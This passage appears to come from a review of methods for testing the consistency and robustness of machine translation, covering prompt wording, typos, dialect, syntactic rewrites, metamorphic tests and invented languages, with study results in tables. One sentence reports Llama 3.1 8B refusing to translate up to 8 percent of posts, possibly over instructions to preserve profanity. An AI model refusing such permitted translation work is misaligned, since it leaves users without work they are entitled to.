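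They first measured how much the wording changed with the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. For advertisements translated from Italian into Spanish, the average distance between the English-prompt and Spanish-prompt versions was 30 characters with the bare request, 34 with the expert role and 83 with the detailed prompt. Some of this difference may be variation between runs, which occurs even at temperature zero. But the much larger distance for the detailed prompt suggests that the prompt's language matters more when the prompt is longer, so tests with bare requests could miss the effect.

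Bove and colleagues then showed the two versions from the detailed prompt side by side to translators, translation lecturers and graduates, with 10 or 11 people for each combination of subject and direction. The raters chose the version they would rather edit for publication. The version from the target-language prompt got more votes than the other on 26 of the 40 texts, fewer on 11 and the same number on three. When a rater had a preference, the estimated chance that it was for the target-language prompt was 65 percent, where 50 percent would mean that the prompt's language had no effect.

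The results are compatible if the effect is small. In the comparison, evaluators saw every difference between two texts highlighted and chose the text they preferred, so their choices could reflect differences in quality too slight to count as errors. An error count would miss these, especially with only four editorials. The language pairs also differ, and an effect between Spanish and Italian may not appear between Spanish and Chinese. A preference for one version doesn't mean that the other was bad. The evidence gives users who write in Spanish or Italian no reason to switch to English.

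### Simple and detailed prompts

Guides for translators often recommend a *translation brief*, which explains what the text is for and who will read it. Studies conflict on whether a brief helps a language model.

*How well do Large Language Models handle Machine Translation?* (2026) found that simple prompts worked better than detailed ones. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 translated marketing and literary texts from Spanish into Czech, using both a simple and a detailed prompt. On a five-point scale, 132 native Czech speakers rated how natural and how grammatical the translations were, and gave reliably higher ratings to those from simple prompts. This contradicted the earlier findings that the study was designed to check.

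The study also used Levenshtein distance to measure consistency. DeepSeek-V3 varied its wording less than the other models, but its literary translations were worse. The study suggests that consistency may reduce creativity. This is plausible for literature, where a translator has to depart from the obvious wording, but a comparison of three models can't establish it, because DeepSeek-V3 might be more consistent and weaker at literary Czech for unrelated reasons.

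Lai and Li got the opposite result on adding detail to the prompt. Their bare request only asked for a translation. Other prompts told the model where the text had appeared or gave it the role of a specialist in journalistic translation, and the translation brief combined this information with the purpose and audience. Experts started the score at 10 and deducted 0.1 for each minor error, 0.3 for each medium one and 0.5 for each major one.

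| Prompt | BLEU | Expert score | Major style errors per translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 48.8 | 7.84 | 2.0 |
| Place of publication | 48.4 | 8.30 | 1.3 |
| Translator's role | 48.3 | 8.35 | 0.9 |
| Full brief | 46.6 | 8.66 | 0.5 |

The experts ranked the prompts in the reverse order from BLEU. BLEU compared each translation with only one reference, so a model lost points for adopting a suitable newspaper style that differed from the reference. The gain from the brief was also narrower than the overall score suggests. Awkward phrasing fell from 38 cases to 19, while phrasing that was merely unidiomatic stayed at about 40 with every prompt.

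The brief may also have led to more mistranslations. Over 12 translations per prompt, the experts found none with the bare request and three with each of the other prompts. Three is very few, and they could be one mistake repeated in all three prompt languages. But the scoring gives major errors of style and meaning the same weight, so a reader who cares mostly about accuracy might not prefer the brief.

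Studies disagree partly because they used different judges. Lai and Li show this directly, because BLEU scores and expert ratings of the same translations gave different best prompts. The Czech readers rated naturalness and grammar, not accuracy or whether the style suited the purpose. But the choice of judge can't be the whole explanation, because the brief's main benefit in the Chinese study was less awkward phrasing, which readers rating naturalness should notice.

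Older models may also have made worse use of long instructions. The Czech study used models from several generations back, while GPT-5.2 is more recent. In a 2024 study by Sui He, which Lai and Li discuss, basic prompts did better than briefs with ChatGPT, which fits this explanation. But the studies also differ in language and type of text, and an editorial may benefit from a brief in ways that a novel does not. To separate these causes, someone would have to run old and new models on the same texts, with the same prompts and raters.

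"Detailed" prompts can also contain different kinds of detail. One of the WMT templates in the study by Schmidtová and colleagues is long because it includes instructions to translate literally and add no explanations, which restrict the form of the answer. A translation brief is long because it describes the readers and purpose, and this information can change which translation is best. Finding that one kind of detail hurts is therefore little evidence about the other.

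In a test of output consistency, it makes more sense to keep the brief's content fixed and change only its wording or language, as Bove and colleagues did. A brief is meant to change the translation, so a request without one is not a fair variant.

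## Small changes to the source sentence

A tester can also keep the prompt fixed and edit the source sentence. This takes more planning because many edits to the source should change the translation, whereas rewording the prompt normally should not. Before running the test, the tester has to decide how each kind of edit should affect the translation.

| Edit | Example | What the translation should do |
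|---|---|---|
| Typo | "examine" → "examime" | Stay the same |
| Spelling variant | "doughnut" → "donut" | Stay the same |
| New number | "43 passengers" → "45 passengers" | Change only the number |
| Added adverb | "modest" → "very modest" | Add only that word |
| New noun | "The poet sleeps" → "The king sleeps" | Change the noun and any words that agree with it |
| Stretched word | "yes" → "yesss" | Depends on whether the reader wants the tone |

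### Building the variants

A careless edit can make a sentence harder to translate. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately, using a program that replaces words in English texts until they become difficult. Average translation quality fell from 0.93 to 0.82 on xCOMET, a metric related to COMET. But the program turned a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting a report into one about an odd old man insulting Marta at the market. Such changes suit the paper's aim of building a harder benchmark, but a lower score on an unrelated sentence is not evidence that a model translates inconsistently.

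Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, took more care to preserve meaning. They tested French tasks other than translation, but their method would suit translation too. They dropped apostrophes, removed accents or added typos, and made a light and a heavy version of each input. The heavy version keeps every edit from the light one and adds more, so a further drop can't come from editing a different set of words. They left numbers unchanged and excluded edits known to produce another real word. For example, removing the accent from *où* ("where") gives *ou* ("or").

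Two language models then checked all 4,200 sets of inputs, and three people with good French reviewed 236 of them. The researchers had to replace only four sets.

### One-word edits in older systems

*The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models* (Fadaee and Monz, 2020) reports an early test of this kind on translation between German and English. It compares two neural networks trained on the same data. One is a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and carries forward a running summary. The other is a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which relates each word directly to all the others.

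They made about 10,000 variants with four kinds of edit: removing a common adverb, raising a number by one to five, changing a person's gender ("he" to "she"), and inserting a common word. To find a place where a word would fit, they looked at the two words on either side and computed

P(w₃ | w₁w₂w₄w₅) = C(w₁w₂w₃w₄w₅) / C(w₁w₂ • w₄w₅)

Here C counts how often a sequence occurs in a large collection of text, and the dot stands for any word. The formula gives the share of cases in which w₃ fills the gap. They inserted w₃ only if this share passed a threshold. They avoided negation, which can restructure a whole sentence.

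The translation should then change by about one word. Fadaee and Monz measured the actual change with Levenshtein distance, counted in pieces of words instead of characters, and with the length of the stretch between the first and last difference. They called a change major if both figures exceeded 10. Major changes occurred in 18 percent of the recurrent network's translations and 13 percent of the Transformer's.

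Annotators also examined 400 randomly chosen cases. They marked a change as unexpected if it did not follow directly from the edit, then ranked the two translations by quality. Quality differed in 26 percent of cases for the recurrent network and 19 percent for the Transformer. The edit could make a translation better or worse, and a difference in quality may be slight, so these rates don't measure how often the models mistranslated.

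Some of the unexpected changes were harmless. When a book title changed from "97 Orchard" to "101 Orchard", the translation switched from "US" to "United States" and from "talks" to "writes". Others destroyed the meaning. One German sentence described an accident involving a coach with 43 elderly passengers. When the number changed to 45, the translation described "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger". Removing "very" before "modest" changed "relieved" to "easier" elsewhere in another sentence. Both systems were much weaker than current models, so the rates are of historical interest, but the distinction between harmless and harmful changes still applies.

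### Swapping phrases and synonyms

In *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021) connected such tests to *compositionality*, the principle that an expression's meaning comes from the meanings of its parts and how they combine. On a strict reading, changing one part of a sentence should change only that part's translation.

One study trained Transformers to translate English into Dutch on about 1 million, 8.6 million and 69 million sentence pairs, with five training runs for each size. Its test for *systematicity* put familiar phrases into new combinations. One version replaced a noun and counted the two translations as consistent if they differed by one word, ignoring changes between the Dutch articles *de* and *het*. Another joined two sentences with "and", changed the first and checked whether the translation of the second stayed identical.

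Their test for *substitutivity* swapped synonyms, using 20 pairs of British and American words, such as "aubergine" and "eggplant", which usually have the same Dutch translation. Two translations counted as consistent only if they were identical in full. The table shows the percentage of consistent pairs in some of these tests.

| Edit | 1 million pairs | 8.6 million | 69 million |
|---|---|---|---|
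| New noun in the subject, simple template sentences | 73 | 84 | 84 |
| New noun in the subject, more complex sentences | 63 | 66 | 64 |
| New noun in the first of two joined sentences | 58 | 67 | 72 |
| Entirely new first sentence | 25 | 39 | 47 |
| British word replaced by American one | 37 | 52 | 63 |

The last three rows use real sentences for the part whose translation should stay the same. More training data usually made the models more consistent, though it hardly helped with new nouns in complex sentences. This improvement was less clear in average quality. Going from 8.6 million to 69 million training pairs raised BLEU by only 1.4 points out of 100, but raised consistency on synonyms by 11 percentage points.

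Many synonym failures occurred in parts of the sentence other than the synonym. On real sentences, the models with the most data translated the synonym consistently in 85 percent of pairs but the whole sentence in only 63 percent, so in roughly a fifth of the pairs only other parts of the translation changed. Some translations were also plainly wrong, such as when "donut" occasionally became *ezel*, the Dutch for "donkey".

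Dankers and colleagues then sorted 900 inconsistent pairs by hand. In the systematicity tests, 40 percent of the inconsistencies involved an error in one of the two translations, 38 percent were rephrasings, 16 percent reflected an ambiguity in the source and 6 percent were formatting differences. For the best-trained models, replacing a noun in a template sentence changed the translation of the real sentence joined to it in 28 percent of cases. If 40 percent of those changes involved an error, about 11 in 100 pairs would contain one. The true figure is probably lower, because models with more training data rephrased more and made fewer mistakes.

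### Reasons not to demand identical wording

A sentence can have several good translations, so a model that writes *atleet* ("athlete") in one context and *sporter* ("sportsman") in another has not necessarily made a mistake. Dankers and colleagues give this as one reason to doubt that models should be fully consistent.

Context can also make a change necessary. Their example is "She hated bananas and she liked dates", where the first half shows that the dates are fruit. If a tester replaced the first half with "She hated parties", a good translator might choose a different word for "dates". The rule that the second sentence must stay the same would penalize the better translation.

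Idioms raise the same difficulty. "By heart" means "from memory", and translating it word by word produces nonsense. Dankers and colleagues found that their models at first translated idioms literally during training, then gradually learned the idiomatic translations. When the researchers surrounded idioms with ten random words, the models went back to translating nearly all of them literally. A system that always translated "heart" the same way would do well on a strict consistency test but would mistranslate idioms such as "by heart".

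These arguments justify some changes, but not most of the ones in the experiment. Dankers and colleagues found no sign that switching between British and American words had prompted a change in style or tone. A slight rephrasing can also alter the meaning. One model translated "the single largest" business sometimes as "the largest" and sometimes as "the only largest". Checking whether translations are equal is therefore a useful way to find suspicious pairs, but someone who reads both languages has to decide which are wrong. Softer scores, including CONSIS and CONSIST, give partial credit for similar wording but don't remove the need for this judgment.

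### Typos in newer systems

In 2018, a few typos could ruin a neural translation. Peters and Martins (2024) asked whether this was still true in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* They compared four systems: OPUS models, which are small Transformers each trained for one language pair; NLLB, a larger translation model that covers 202 languages; Tower, an open language model tuned for translation; and GPT-3.5, a general language model.

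The researchers added typos to between 10 and 100 percent of the words in each source text. They fitted a straight line to the fall in COMET scores as typos increased. Its slope estimates how many points a system would lose if every word contained a typo. They gave COMET the clean source because typos might otherwise have affected the metric as well as the translation.

The table gives their results for French to English, on a scale of 0 to 100.

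| | COMET on clean text | Loss: letters swapped | Loss: letter dropped | Loss: letter doubled | Loss: neighboring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 89.2 | 66.0 | 50.7 | 33.0 | 66.1 |
| NLLB | 89.3 | 20.8 | 17.1 | 5.4 | 21.8 |
| Tower | 89.6 | 27.6 | 17.9 | 4.4 | 31.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.5 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 8.6 |

The four systems are almost equal on clean text, but when two letters are swapped in every word, OPUS's score drops about eleven times as much as GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5's robustness varies by language, and swapped letters lowered its Korean-to-English score by 20.9 points.

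Model size and the number of languages don't fully explain the improvement. A version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters held up much better than M2M, another multilingual translation model of nearly the same size, which did almost as badly as OPUS.

Real text contains far fewer typos. An earlier study estimated that 2.18 percent of the English words in one collection of Reddit posts were misspelled. Based on the slopes for wrong keys in English-to-French translation, that rate would lower scores by about 1.6 points for OPUS and 0.2 for GPT-3.5, and a user might notice only the OPUS loss.

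Peters and Martins also compared translations of social media posts with translations of the same posts after people had corrected them by hand. They scored both with COMET-Kiwi, a metric that needs no reference translation. From English to German, translations of the original posts scored 6.5 points lower than those of the corrected posts with OPUS and 1.2 points lower with GPT-3.5.

Correcting the source before translation helped weak systems most. On heavily misspelled text, a neural spelling corrector raised OPUS's score by more than 40 points but slightly lowered GPT-3.5's. On the Reddit posts, correction lowered the average score of all four systems by at least one point. With Tower, the neural corrector improved 29 percent of the translations and worsened 35 percent. A correction method that works on artificial typos may therefore make translations of real posts worse.

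Later tests on newer open models still found losses. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They put typos in the source sentence but not in the instruction. Their program imitates human typing by favoring longer words, replacing letters with neighboring keys, and swapping letters only when different hands would type them. People judged 10 of 15 English sentences with these typos to be natural, compared with about 5 of 15 from a program that ignored the keyboard.

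How realistic the typos were mattered only when there were many of them. In one comparison with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, translation scores at a 10 percent typo rate were 35.4 with realistic typos and 35.5 with cruder ones. At 70 percent, the scores were 29.7 with realistic typos and 24.2 with cruder ones. Crude typos may therefore exaggerate the damage in a stress test but give similar results to realistic ones at rates closer to ordinary writing.

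Zhao and colleagues found that sample translations or answers in the prompt improved scores but did not reduce the loss from typos. Typos also hurt the Gemma models less when translating from English than into it. Peters and Martins had found the same pattern in Tower, but typos often hurt NLLB less in the opposite direction, so tests should cover both directions.

Larger models appear to be less affected. On average across five tasks, including translation, a 10 percent typo rate lowered the smallest Gemma model's score by 9.9 percent and the largest one's by 3.7 percent. In the French tests by Yu and colleagues, which used models of up to 32 billion parameters, the heavy edits lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Today's leading models are stronger than any of these and may be affected even less, at least in languages with plenty of training data.

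### Dialect, speech and punctuation

A source sentence may differ from standard writing because it is in dialect, not because it contains a mistake. *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness to dialect as performance on dialect divided by performance on standard Japanese. A model that scores 0.72 on dialect and 0.90 on standard input gets 0.80. The ratio lets researchers compare models of different strength, but a model that is equally bad at both gets a perfect score of 1.

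One remedy is to rewrite dialect in the standard language before translating it. *ViDia2Std* (2026) found that this improved translation from Vietnamese into English with every system tested. Some translations got worse, however. Errors in the rewriting caused 17.5 percent of those cases. The largest group, 46.8 percent, came from the translation system, which sometimes translated a good standard sentence much worse than the original dialect. Fadaee and Monz found the same kind of instability with one-word edits.

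*Mind the Pause* (2026) reports that hesitations and other disfluencies in 100 real transcripts of speech in Indian languages also lowered the BLEU scores of a Qwen and a Llama model, by 2.0 to 4.7 points.

Missing punctuation is harder to classify, because it can make the source ambiguous. "The doctor, said the nurse, was late" means something else without its commas, and no translator could be sure which meaning the writer intended. *Assessing and Improving Punctuation Robustness in English-Marathi Machine Translation* (2026) found that restoring punctuation before translation consistently improved the result. A tester who removes punctuation should first check that a person could still recover the meaning, because otherwise a changed translation is weak evidence about the model.

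### When the edit carries style

People often write "yesss" or "gonna" on purpose, so a translation that ignores the difference between "yes" and "yesss" loses part of the message. On this view, a test that requires the same translation for both gives a model a better score for removing the writer's style.

Professional translators don't follow a single rule for nonstandard writing. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) compares the instructions behind four sets of translated social media posts. It sorts nonstandard writing into 12 types and records what translators did with each. In the table, "match" means using an equivalent in the target language, such as "lol" for the French *mdr*.

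| In the source | RoCS-MT | FooTweets | MMTC | PFSMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Stretched words | Correct | Match | Match | Match |
| Abbreviations such as "gonna" | Correct | Correct | Correct | Match |
| Acronyms such as "TBH" | Expand if natural | Expand if natural | Match | Match |
| Unusual punctuation | Correct | Copy | Copy | Copy |

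All four sets correct spelling and grammar, which supports the usual expectation that a typo should not affect the translation. But RoCS-MT and PFSMB agree on only five of the 12 types, so a translation that is right under one set's rules can score worse against another set's reference.

Nishimwe and colleagues tested this by adding each set's rules to the prompts of three language models. On RoCS-MT, Gemma 2 9B scored higher with that set's own rules than with the other three sets' rules, which all lowered its score. On MMTC, adding rules raised its COMET score by up to 9 points, mainly because the model stopped leaving out usernames. Tower's translations hardly changed when the rules did, so it would score well on a consistency test.

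The rules didn't always work even for Gemma. "Correct the spelling" and "keep stretched words" can conflict, and some attempts to reproduce stretched words ended in endlessly repeated letters. Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate up to 8 percent of posts in some sets, perhaps because the rules required it to preserve profanity.

So the objection is right about "yesss" but not about every edit. A tester can separate slips, which the writer would correct if asked, from choices, which the writer would defend. Slips shouldn't change the translation, but for choices the tester has to decide what the reader needs and put it in the prompt. Someone reading a product review in dialect may only want the content, while a novelist's translator has to keep the voice. *Sometimes We Want Translationese* (2021), which used sentences with scrambled word order, similarly concluded that how closely a model should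 follow an altered source depends on what the translation is for.

The scoring has to follow the same decision about style. If style doesn't matter, Nishimwe and colleagues recommend a metric that needs no reference, or several references that range from standard to informal. If it does, they suggest giving the same rules to the translation model and to a language model that judges the result. Metrics without references aren't completely neutral, however. COMET-Kiwi gave most versions similar scores but usually scored the least standard ones lower, so a model could lose points for keeping the writer's style as instructed.

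## Changing the grammatical structure of the source

A tester can also keep the words of a source sentence and change its grammar. "The doctor examined the child" and "The child was examined by the doctor" describe the same event, so a reliable model should translate both well. The two translations don't have to match, because a good translator might keep the passive in one language and avoid it in another. Syntactic variants are therefore better for measuring whether translation quality stays stable than whether the output stays the same.

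### Making the variants

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) produce syntactic variants automatically in two stages. First, a parser (a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure) finds the subject, object and other parts of the main clause. Fixed rules determine which of eight changes the sentence allows, and one of these is chosen at random. Second, the language model Llama 3.3 70B receives the sentence, the chosen change and the relevant parts, and writes the new version. It may edit only the main clause.

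The eight changes are four pairs, since each works in both directions.

| Change | One form | The other form |
|---|---|---|
| Active and passive | The nurse moved the patient. | The patient was moved by the nurse. |
| Extraposition | That the dose was wrong surprised nobody. | It surprised nobody that the dose was wrong. |
| Position of the question word | Which form did she sign? | She signed which form? |
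| Position of the indirect object | She sent the patient a form. | She sent a form to the patient. |

The rules prevent some bad rewrites. They exclude "have" as a main verb, because "The hospital has two entrances" would become "Two entrances are had by the hospital". They also allow a passive sentence to be made active only if it has a "by" phrase. Without one, as in "The patient was moved", the active version would need an invented subject.

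A tester can also move a whole clause, turning "When the alarm rang, the nurse left" into "The nurse left when the alarm rang". Unlike moving a clause, adding one adds meaning, so the translation should gain the new clause while the rest stays correct.

### Checking meaning and emphasis

Kostić and colleagues aimed for variants that are true in exactly the same situations as the original. Grammatical rules alone can't guarantee this. "Every doctor examined one patient" could mean a different patient for each doctor, but "One patient was examined by every doctor" suggests that they all saw the same person. Restructuring a sentence can also change who a pronoun seems to refer to. If "The nurse called the doctor because she was late" becomes "The doctor was called by the nurse because she was late", a reader may change their mind about who was late.

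Changing a sentence's structure can shift its emphasis even when the facts stay the same. "The child was examined by the doctor" reads naturally after a sentence about the child, but less so after one about the doctor. If a tester puts a version that doesn't fit the context back into a paragraph, the translation may sound awkward even though the model translated the sentence correctly.

To check a variant, a person can answer the same questions about it and the original, such as who did what to whom and how many people were involved, and then read each version in its surrounding paragraph. Kostić and colleagues describe no human check of their rewrites, so faulty rewrites may explain some of the losses they measured.

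If the only reference is a translation of the active sentence, BLEU will give a lower score to a correct translation of the passive variant that stays in the passive. The tester needs either a separate reference for each variant or a metric that doesn't use references.

### Results from question answering

Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models on answering questions, not translation. The table shows how far average scores fell when the researchers changed the questions' grammar and when they replaced words with synonyms.

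| Benchmark | Task | Changed grammar | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions, percent correct | 1.64 | 7.72 |
| SQuAD | Finding an answer in a passage, word overlap out of 100 | 2.72 | 3.38 |
| AMEGA | Open clinical questions, points out of 50 | 0.54 | 1.25 |

They concluded that the models depend more on particular words than on sentence structure. However, some of the larger loss from synonyms may come from damaged terms. In their example, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the synonym program changed the correct answer from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", which is not the name of Maslow's theory. The grammatical changes kept the terms intact, so their smaller effect is easier to interpret.

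Grammatical changes reduced larger models' performance more than smaller models' on MMLU (a correlation of 0.72 between size and loss) but less on SQuAD (−0.79). The MMLU result is partly an artifact, because the two weakest models had little room to fall. They scored 13.3 and 25.7 percent on the original questions, and guessing among four answers gives 25. A translation test can mislead in the same way if a model already translates the original sentences badly.

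Small losses changed some rankings. On SQuAD, GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th place to 9th after the grammatical changes, even though its own score fell, because many of the scores were close together. The MMLU ranking hardly moved. These results make it plausible that grammar also has a modest effect on translation, but they don't show its size, because a translator has to rebuild the sentence's structure in another language, while a model answering a multiple-choice question only has to pick a letter.

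### Replacing a word and comparing the grammar

A *metamorphic test* checks whether the outputs for related inputs have a required relation to each other. It needs no reference translation, so a tester can run it on any text. Researchers developed several such tests for commercial translation systems before people commonly translated with language models.

He, Meister and Su (2019), in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, assumed that if two source sentences have the same grammar, their translations usually will too. Their test has four steps:

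1. BERT, an early language model, suggests replacements for one noun or adjective that fit the rest of the sentence.
2. The translation system translates the original and all the new versions.
3. A parser labels the grammatical relations between words in each translation, such as the relation between a verb and its subject.
4. A program compares each new translation with the original one and flags those that differ by more than a threshold.

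The program measures the difference by counting how often each kind of relation occurs:

D = Σ |nᵣ − n′ᵣ|

Here nᵣ is the number of times relation r occurs in the original translation, and n′ᵣ is the number in the new one. If the new translation has one more subject and one fewer modifier, D is 2. Moving "on Friday" from the end of a sentence to the beginning leaves D at zero, which is an advantage over comparing characters.

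In one example, Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, as well as the same sentence with "cute people". But it translated the version with "tall people" into Chinese that meant "I live on campus, I am tall."

The researchers tested how Google Translate and Bing Microsoft Translator translated 200 English sentences from CNN articles into Chinese. The test flagged 92 cases for Google, of which 64 contained a real error, and 100 for Bing, of which 70 did. These shares, 69.5 and 70 percent, are the test's *precision*. When the researchers compared characters instead of grammar, precision fell to 55 and 58.8 percent. With a higher threshold, the test was more precise but flagged fewer cases. For Bing, raising the threshold from 4 to 15 increased precision to about 86 percent.

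False alarms had three main causes. BERT sometimes suggested a word that made no sense, such as "on the fact" for "on the way". The parser made mistakes. And sometimes both translations in a pair were correct despite having different grammar, like "10 years from now" and "after 10 years".

### Translating a phrase on its own

*Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (He, Meister and Su, 2020) keeps a noun phrase fixed and changes the text around it. The term "referential transparency" comes from programming, where an expression is referentially transparent if replacing it with its value never changes the result. A noun phrase should likewise have a similar translation wherever it appears.

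The program Purity uses a parser to extract noun phrases from a sentence. It keeps those with at most ten words, at least three of which carry meaning, unlike "the" and "is". The translation system then translates the phrase alone and inside the full sentence or a longer phrase. Purity counts how many words in the phrase's translation are missing from the longer translation, treating each Chinese character as a word. If the count exceeds a threshold, it flags the pair.

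For example, Bing correctly translated "a movie based on Bad Blood" into Chinese, but its translation of "Holmes in a movie based on Bad Blood" meant that Holmes' blood becomes bad based on a movie.

On the same 200 CNN sentences, Purity found 123 incorrect translations by Google and 142 by Bing, with precision of 79.3 and 78.3 percent. For these results, Purity used the strictest threshold, flagging a pair if even one character was missing. When it allowed two missing characters, it flagged 122 of the 620 pairs, and 115 of those contained an error.

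Purity can only test sentences that contain a suitable phrase, which 139 of the 200 did. It may also work less well in languages where words change form with their grammatical role. "The old man" is *der alte Mann* in German as a subject but *den alten Mann* as an object, so Purity would count two of the three words as missing even though both translations are correct. A tester using German would have to reduce words to their basic forms before comparing them.

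### Removing parts of a sentence

Some translation errors remain when a tester replaces a word but disappear when the tester simplifies the sentence. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "A similarly affecting scene comes a little later in the movie." Google's Chinese translation mistranslated "affecting" as "influencing" instead of "moving". Replacing "comes" with "occurs", or "movie" with "film", left the error in place, so comparing those translations did not reveal it. When the researchers removed "similarly", Google translated "affecting" correctly, and the difference between the two translations revealed the error.

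Their program first splits a complicated sentence into simple ones. It then finds the core of each, such as a subject, verb and object, and removes other words step by step. Rules based on grammatical relations determine which words the program must keep, which it can remove, and which it can remove only together with another word. The program then counts the words in the shortened sentence's translation that don't occur in the full sentence's translation. A correct translation of the shorter sentence should add few words.

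The rules are meant to preserve the core meaning, but they allow the program to remove "not", which would reverse the meaning of a sentence like "The doctor did not examine the child". Fadaee and Monz avoided such edits in their one-word tests.

Zhang and colleagues used 1,200 sentences, and 20 graduate students judged the flagged pairs. The table compares their results with those of the two earlier tests. The first row counts flagged cases that contained an error, while the other two rows count incorrect translations.

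| Test | Source sentences | Errors, Google | Errors, Bing | Precision, Google | Precision, Bing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word | 200 | 64 | 70 | 69.5% | 70.0% |
| Translate a phrase alone | 200 | 123 | 142 | 79.3% | 78.3% |
| Remove parts | 1,200 | 5,073 | 5,100 | 64.5% | 65.4% |

The result in the last row is far less impressive than it looks. The program made about 950 shortened sentences from every 100 originals, and Zhang and colleagues removed only exact duplicates from the list of incorrect translations. One mistranslated word could therefore count several times if it appeared in several shortened versions of the same sentence.

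The precision also has to be compared with how often the systems made mistakes anyway. The study's figures for the share of errors in the original sentences that the test found imply that about 69 percent of Google's translations of those sentences, and about 77 percent of Bing's, contained an error. Picking original sentences at random would therefore have found errors about as often as the test did, although this comparison is rough because long sentences produce more pairs than short ones. At a threshold of 6, however, precision rose to 80.9 percent for Google and 84.3 percent for Bing, so large differences between translations were a better sign of errors than small ones.

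The test's main advantage is that it finds more of the errors. It found 73 percent of the errors in Google's translations of the original sentences, compared with 19 percent for the phrase test and 12 percent for the word-replacement test.

### Why these tests raise false alarms

*Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (Xie, Jin and colleagues, 2023) examines why five metamorphic tests give wrong results. One of them inserts an optional phrase and checks that the new translation keeps the grammatical structure of the original translation. With Google Translate from English to Chinese, 88.2 percent of this test's false alarms occurred because it could not recognize synonyms. Of the errors that the word-replacement test missed, 52.9 percent were translations with the right structure but the wrong meaning.

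Their solution was to match each part of one translation with the corresponding part of the other and compare their meanings. This raised F1, a score that combines precision with the share of errors found, by an average of 29.9 percent over the five original methods.

All these figures come from older commercial systems, so they are weak evidence of how often current models make mistakes. They may also overstate how precise the tests would be today. False alarms from synonyms and parser errors depend mostly on the test, so a better translator won't eliminate them. If a new model made a tenth as many real errors and the number of false alarms stayed the same, a test's precision would fall from 70 percent to about 19 percent. The tests can still find sentences worth checking, but many of the sentences they flag will be false alarms.

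### Artificial languages

Human languages make these comparisons difficult because a sentence can have many correct translations. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, avoided this by inventing pairs of languages in which each sentence has a known translation. Each rule describes both languages at once. A simple example uses English and Japanese:

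VP → ⟨V NP, NP V⟩

One rule forms a verb phrase (VP) from a verb (V) followed by a noun phrase (NP) in English, and in the reverse order in Japanese. Other rules pair words, such as "open" and *akemasu*. Applying the same rules in both languages produces "I open the box" and *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*.

The experiments used made-up words, so the models couldn't have seen the languages during training. Each prompt contained the complete grammar and one sentence, with no sample translations. In most experiments, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected translation exactly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers as the number of rules grew. Most of the added rules were vocabulary.

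| Rules | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 96.7 | 97.5 | 4.6 |
| 837 | 91.2 | 57.5 | 0.8 |
| 4,037 | 75.0 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 8,037 | 48.7 | 1.3 | 0 |

Longer sentences were harder too. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 95 percent on sentences of about five words to 73 percent on sentences of about 36 words.

**Word order** hardly affected GPT-5's accuracy. The source language always used subject-verb-object order, as English does. The target language used the same order, put the verb last, or reversed the order completely. At any given grammar size, accuracy differed by at most about 7 percentage points across the three orders. Petty and colleagues concluded that models can reorder words when they have the rules.

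This doesn't hold for the smaller models. With the smallest grammar, GPT-5-nano got 89 percent of translations right when the word order stayed the same, 12 percent when the verb moved to the end and 8 percent when the order was reversed. It still produced the right set of words about 80 percent of the time, so most of its errors were in word order and would have been missed by a metric that ignores it.

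Two of the experiments tested GPT-5 on the same change in word order with about 8,000 rules, but it scored 48.7 percent in one and 21.2 percent in the other. The invented languages or the sampled sentences must have differed in some way that affected the score much more than word order did. A tester who builds artificial languages should therefore make several for each condition before attributing a difference to grammar.

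**Morphology**, the way words change form, had a large effect on accuracy. In some of the languages, verbs took endings that matched the subject, as in "she walks." With grammars of only 25 rules, GPT-5 was right 99.6 percent of the time when neither language had these endings, but only 40 to 45 percent of the time when one or both did. The difficulty of keeping track of a large grammar can't explain the drop with grammars this small.

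Checking translations against exact answers also showed that ordinary metrics can give flawed translations high scores. With 8,037 rules, GPT-5 got fewer than half of its translations completely right, but it scored 90.9 out of 100 on chrF++ because most of its words were correct even when a sentence contained a mistake.

Even in an invented language, a sentence can have more than one acceptable translation. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (2025) tested models on languages derived from French and Latin. For some of the French-based languages, it gave half credit when the only error was a misplaced adjective. For the Latin-based ones, it ignored word order because Latin word order is fairly free.

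Full control over the languages lets a researcher change one grammatical feature and know what the translation should be, but the test leaves out much of what makes translation hard. The languages that Petty and colleagues invented had no prepositional phrases and little ambiguity, and each word had a fixed counterpart, so the models never had to decide what a writer meant or which sentence sounded natural. GPT-5 is also no longer a leading model. The results are most useful for showing that a model can handle one kind of grammatical change easily and fail on another.

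### Test suites for particular constructions

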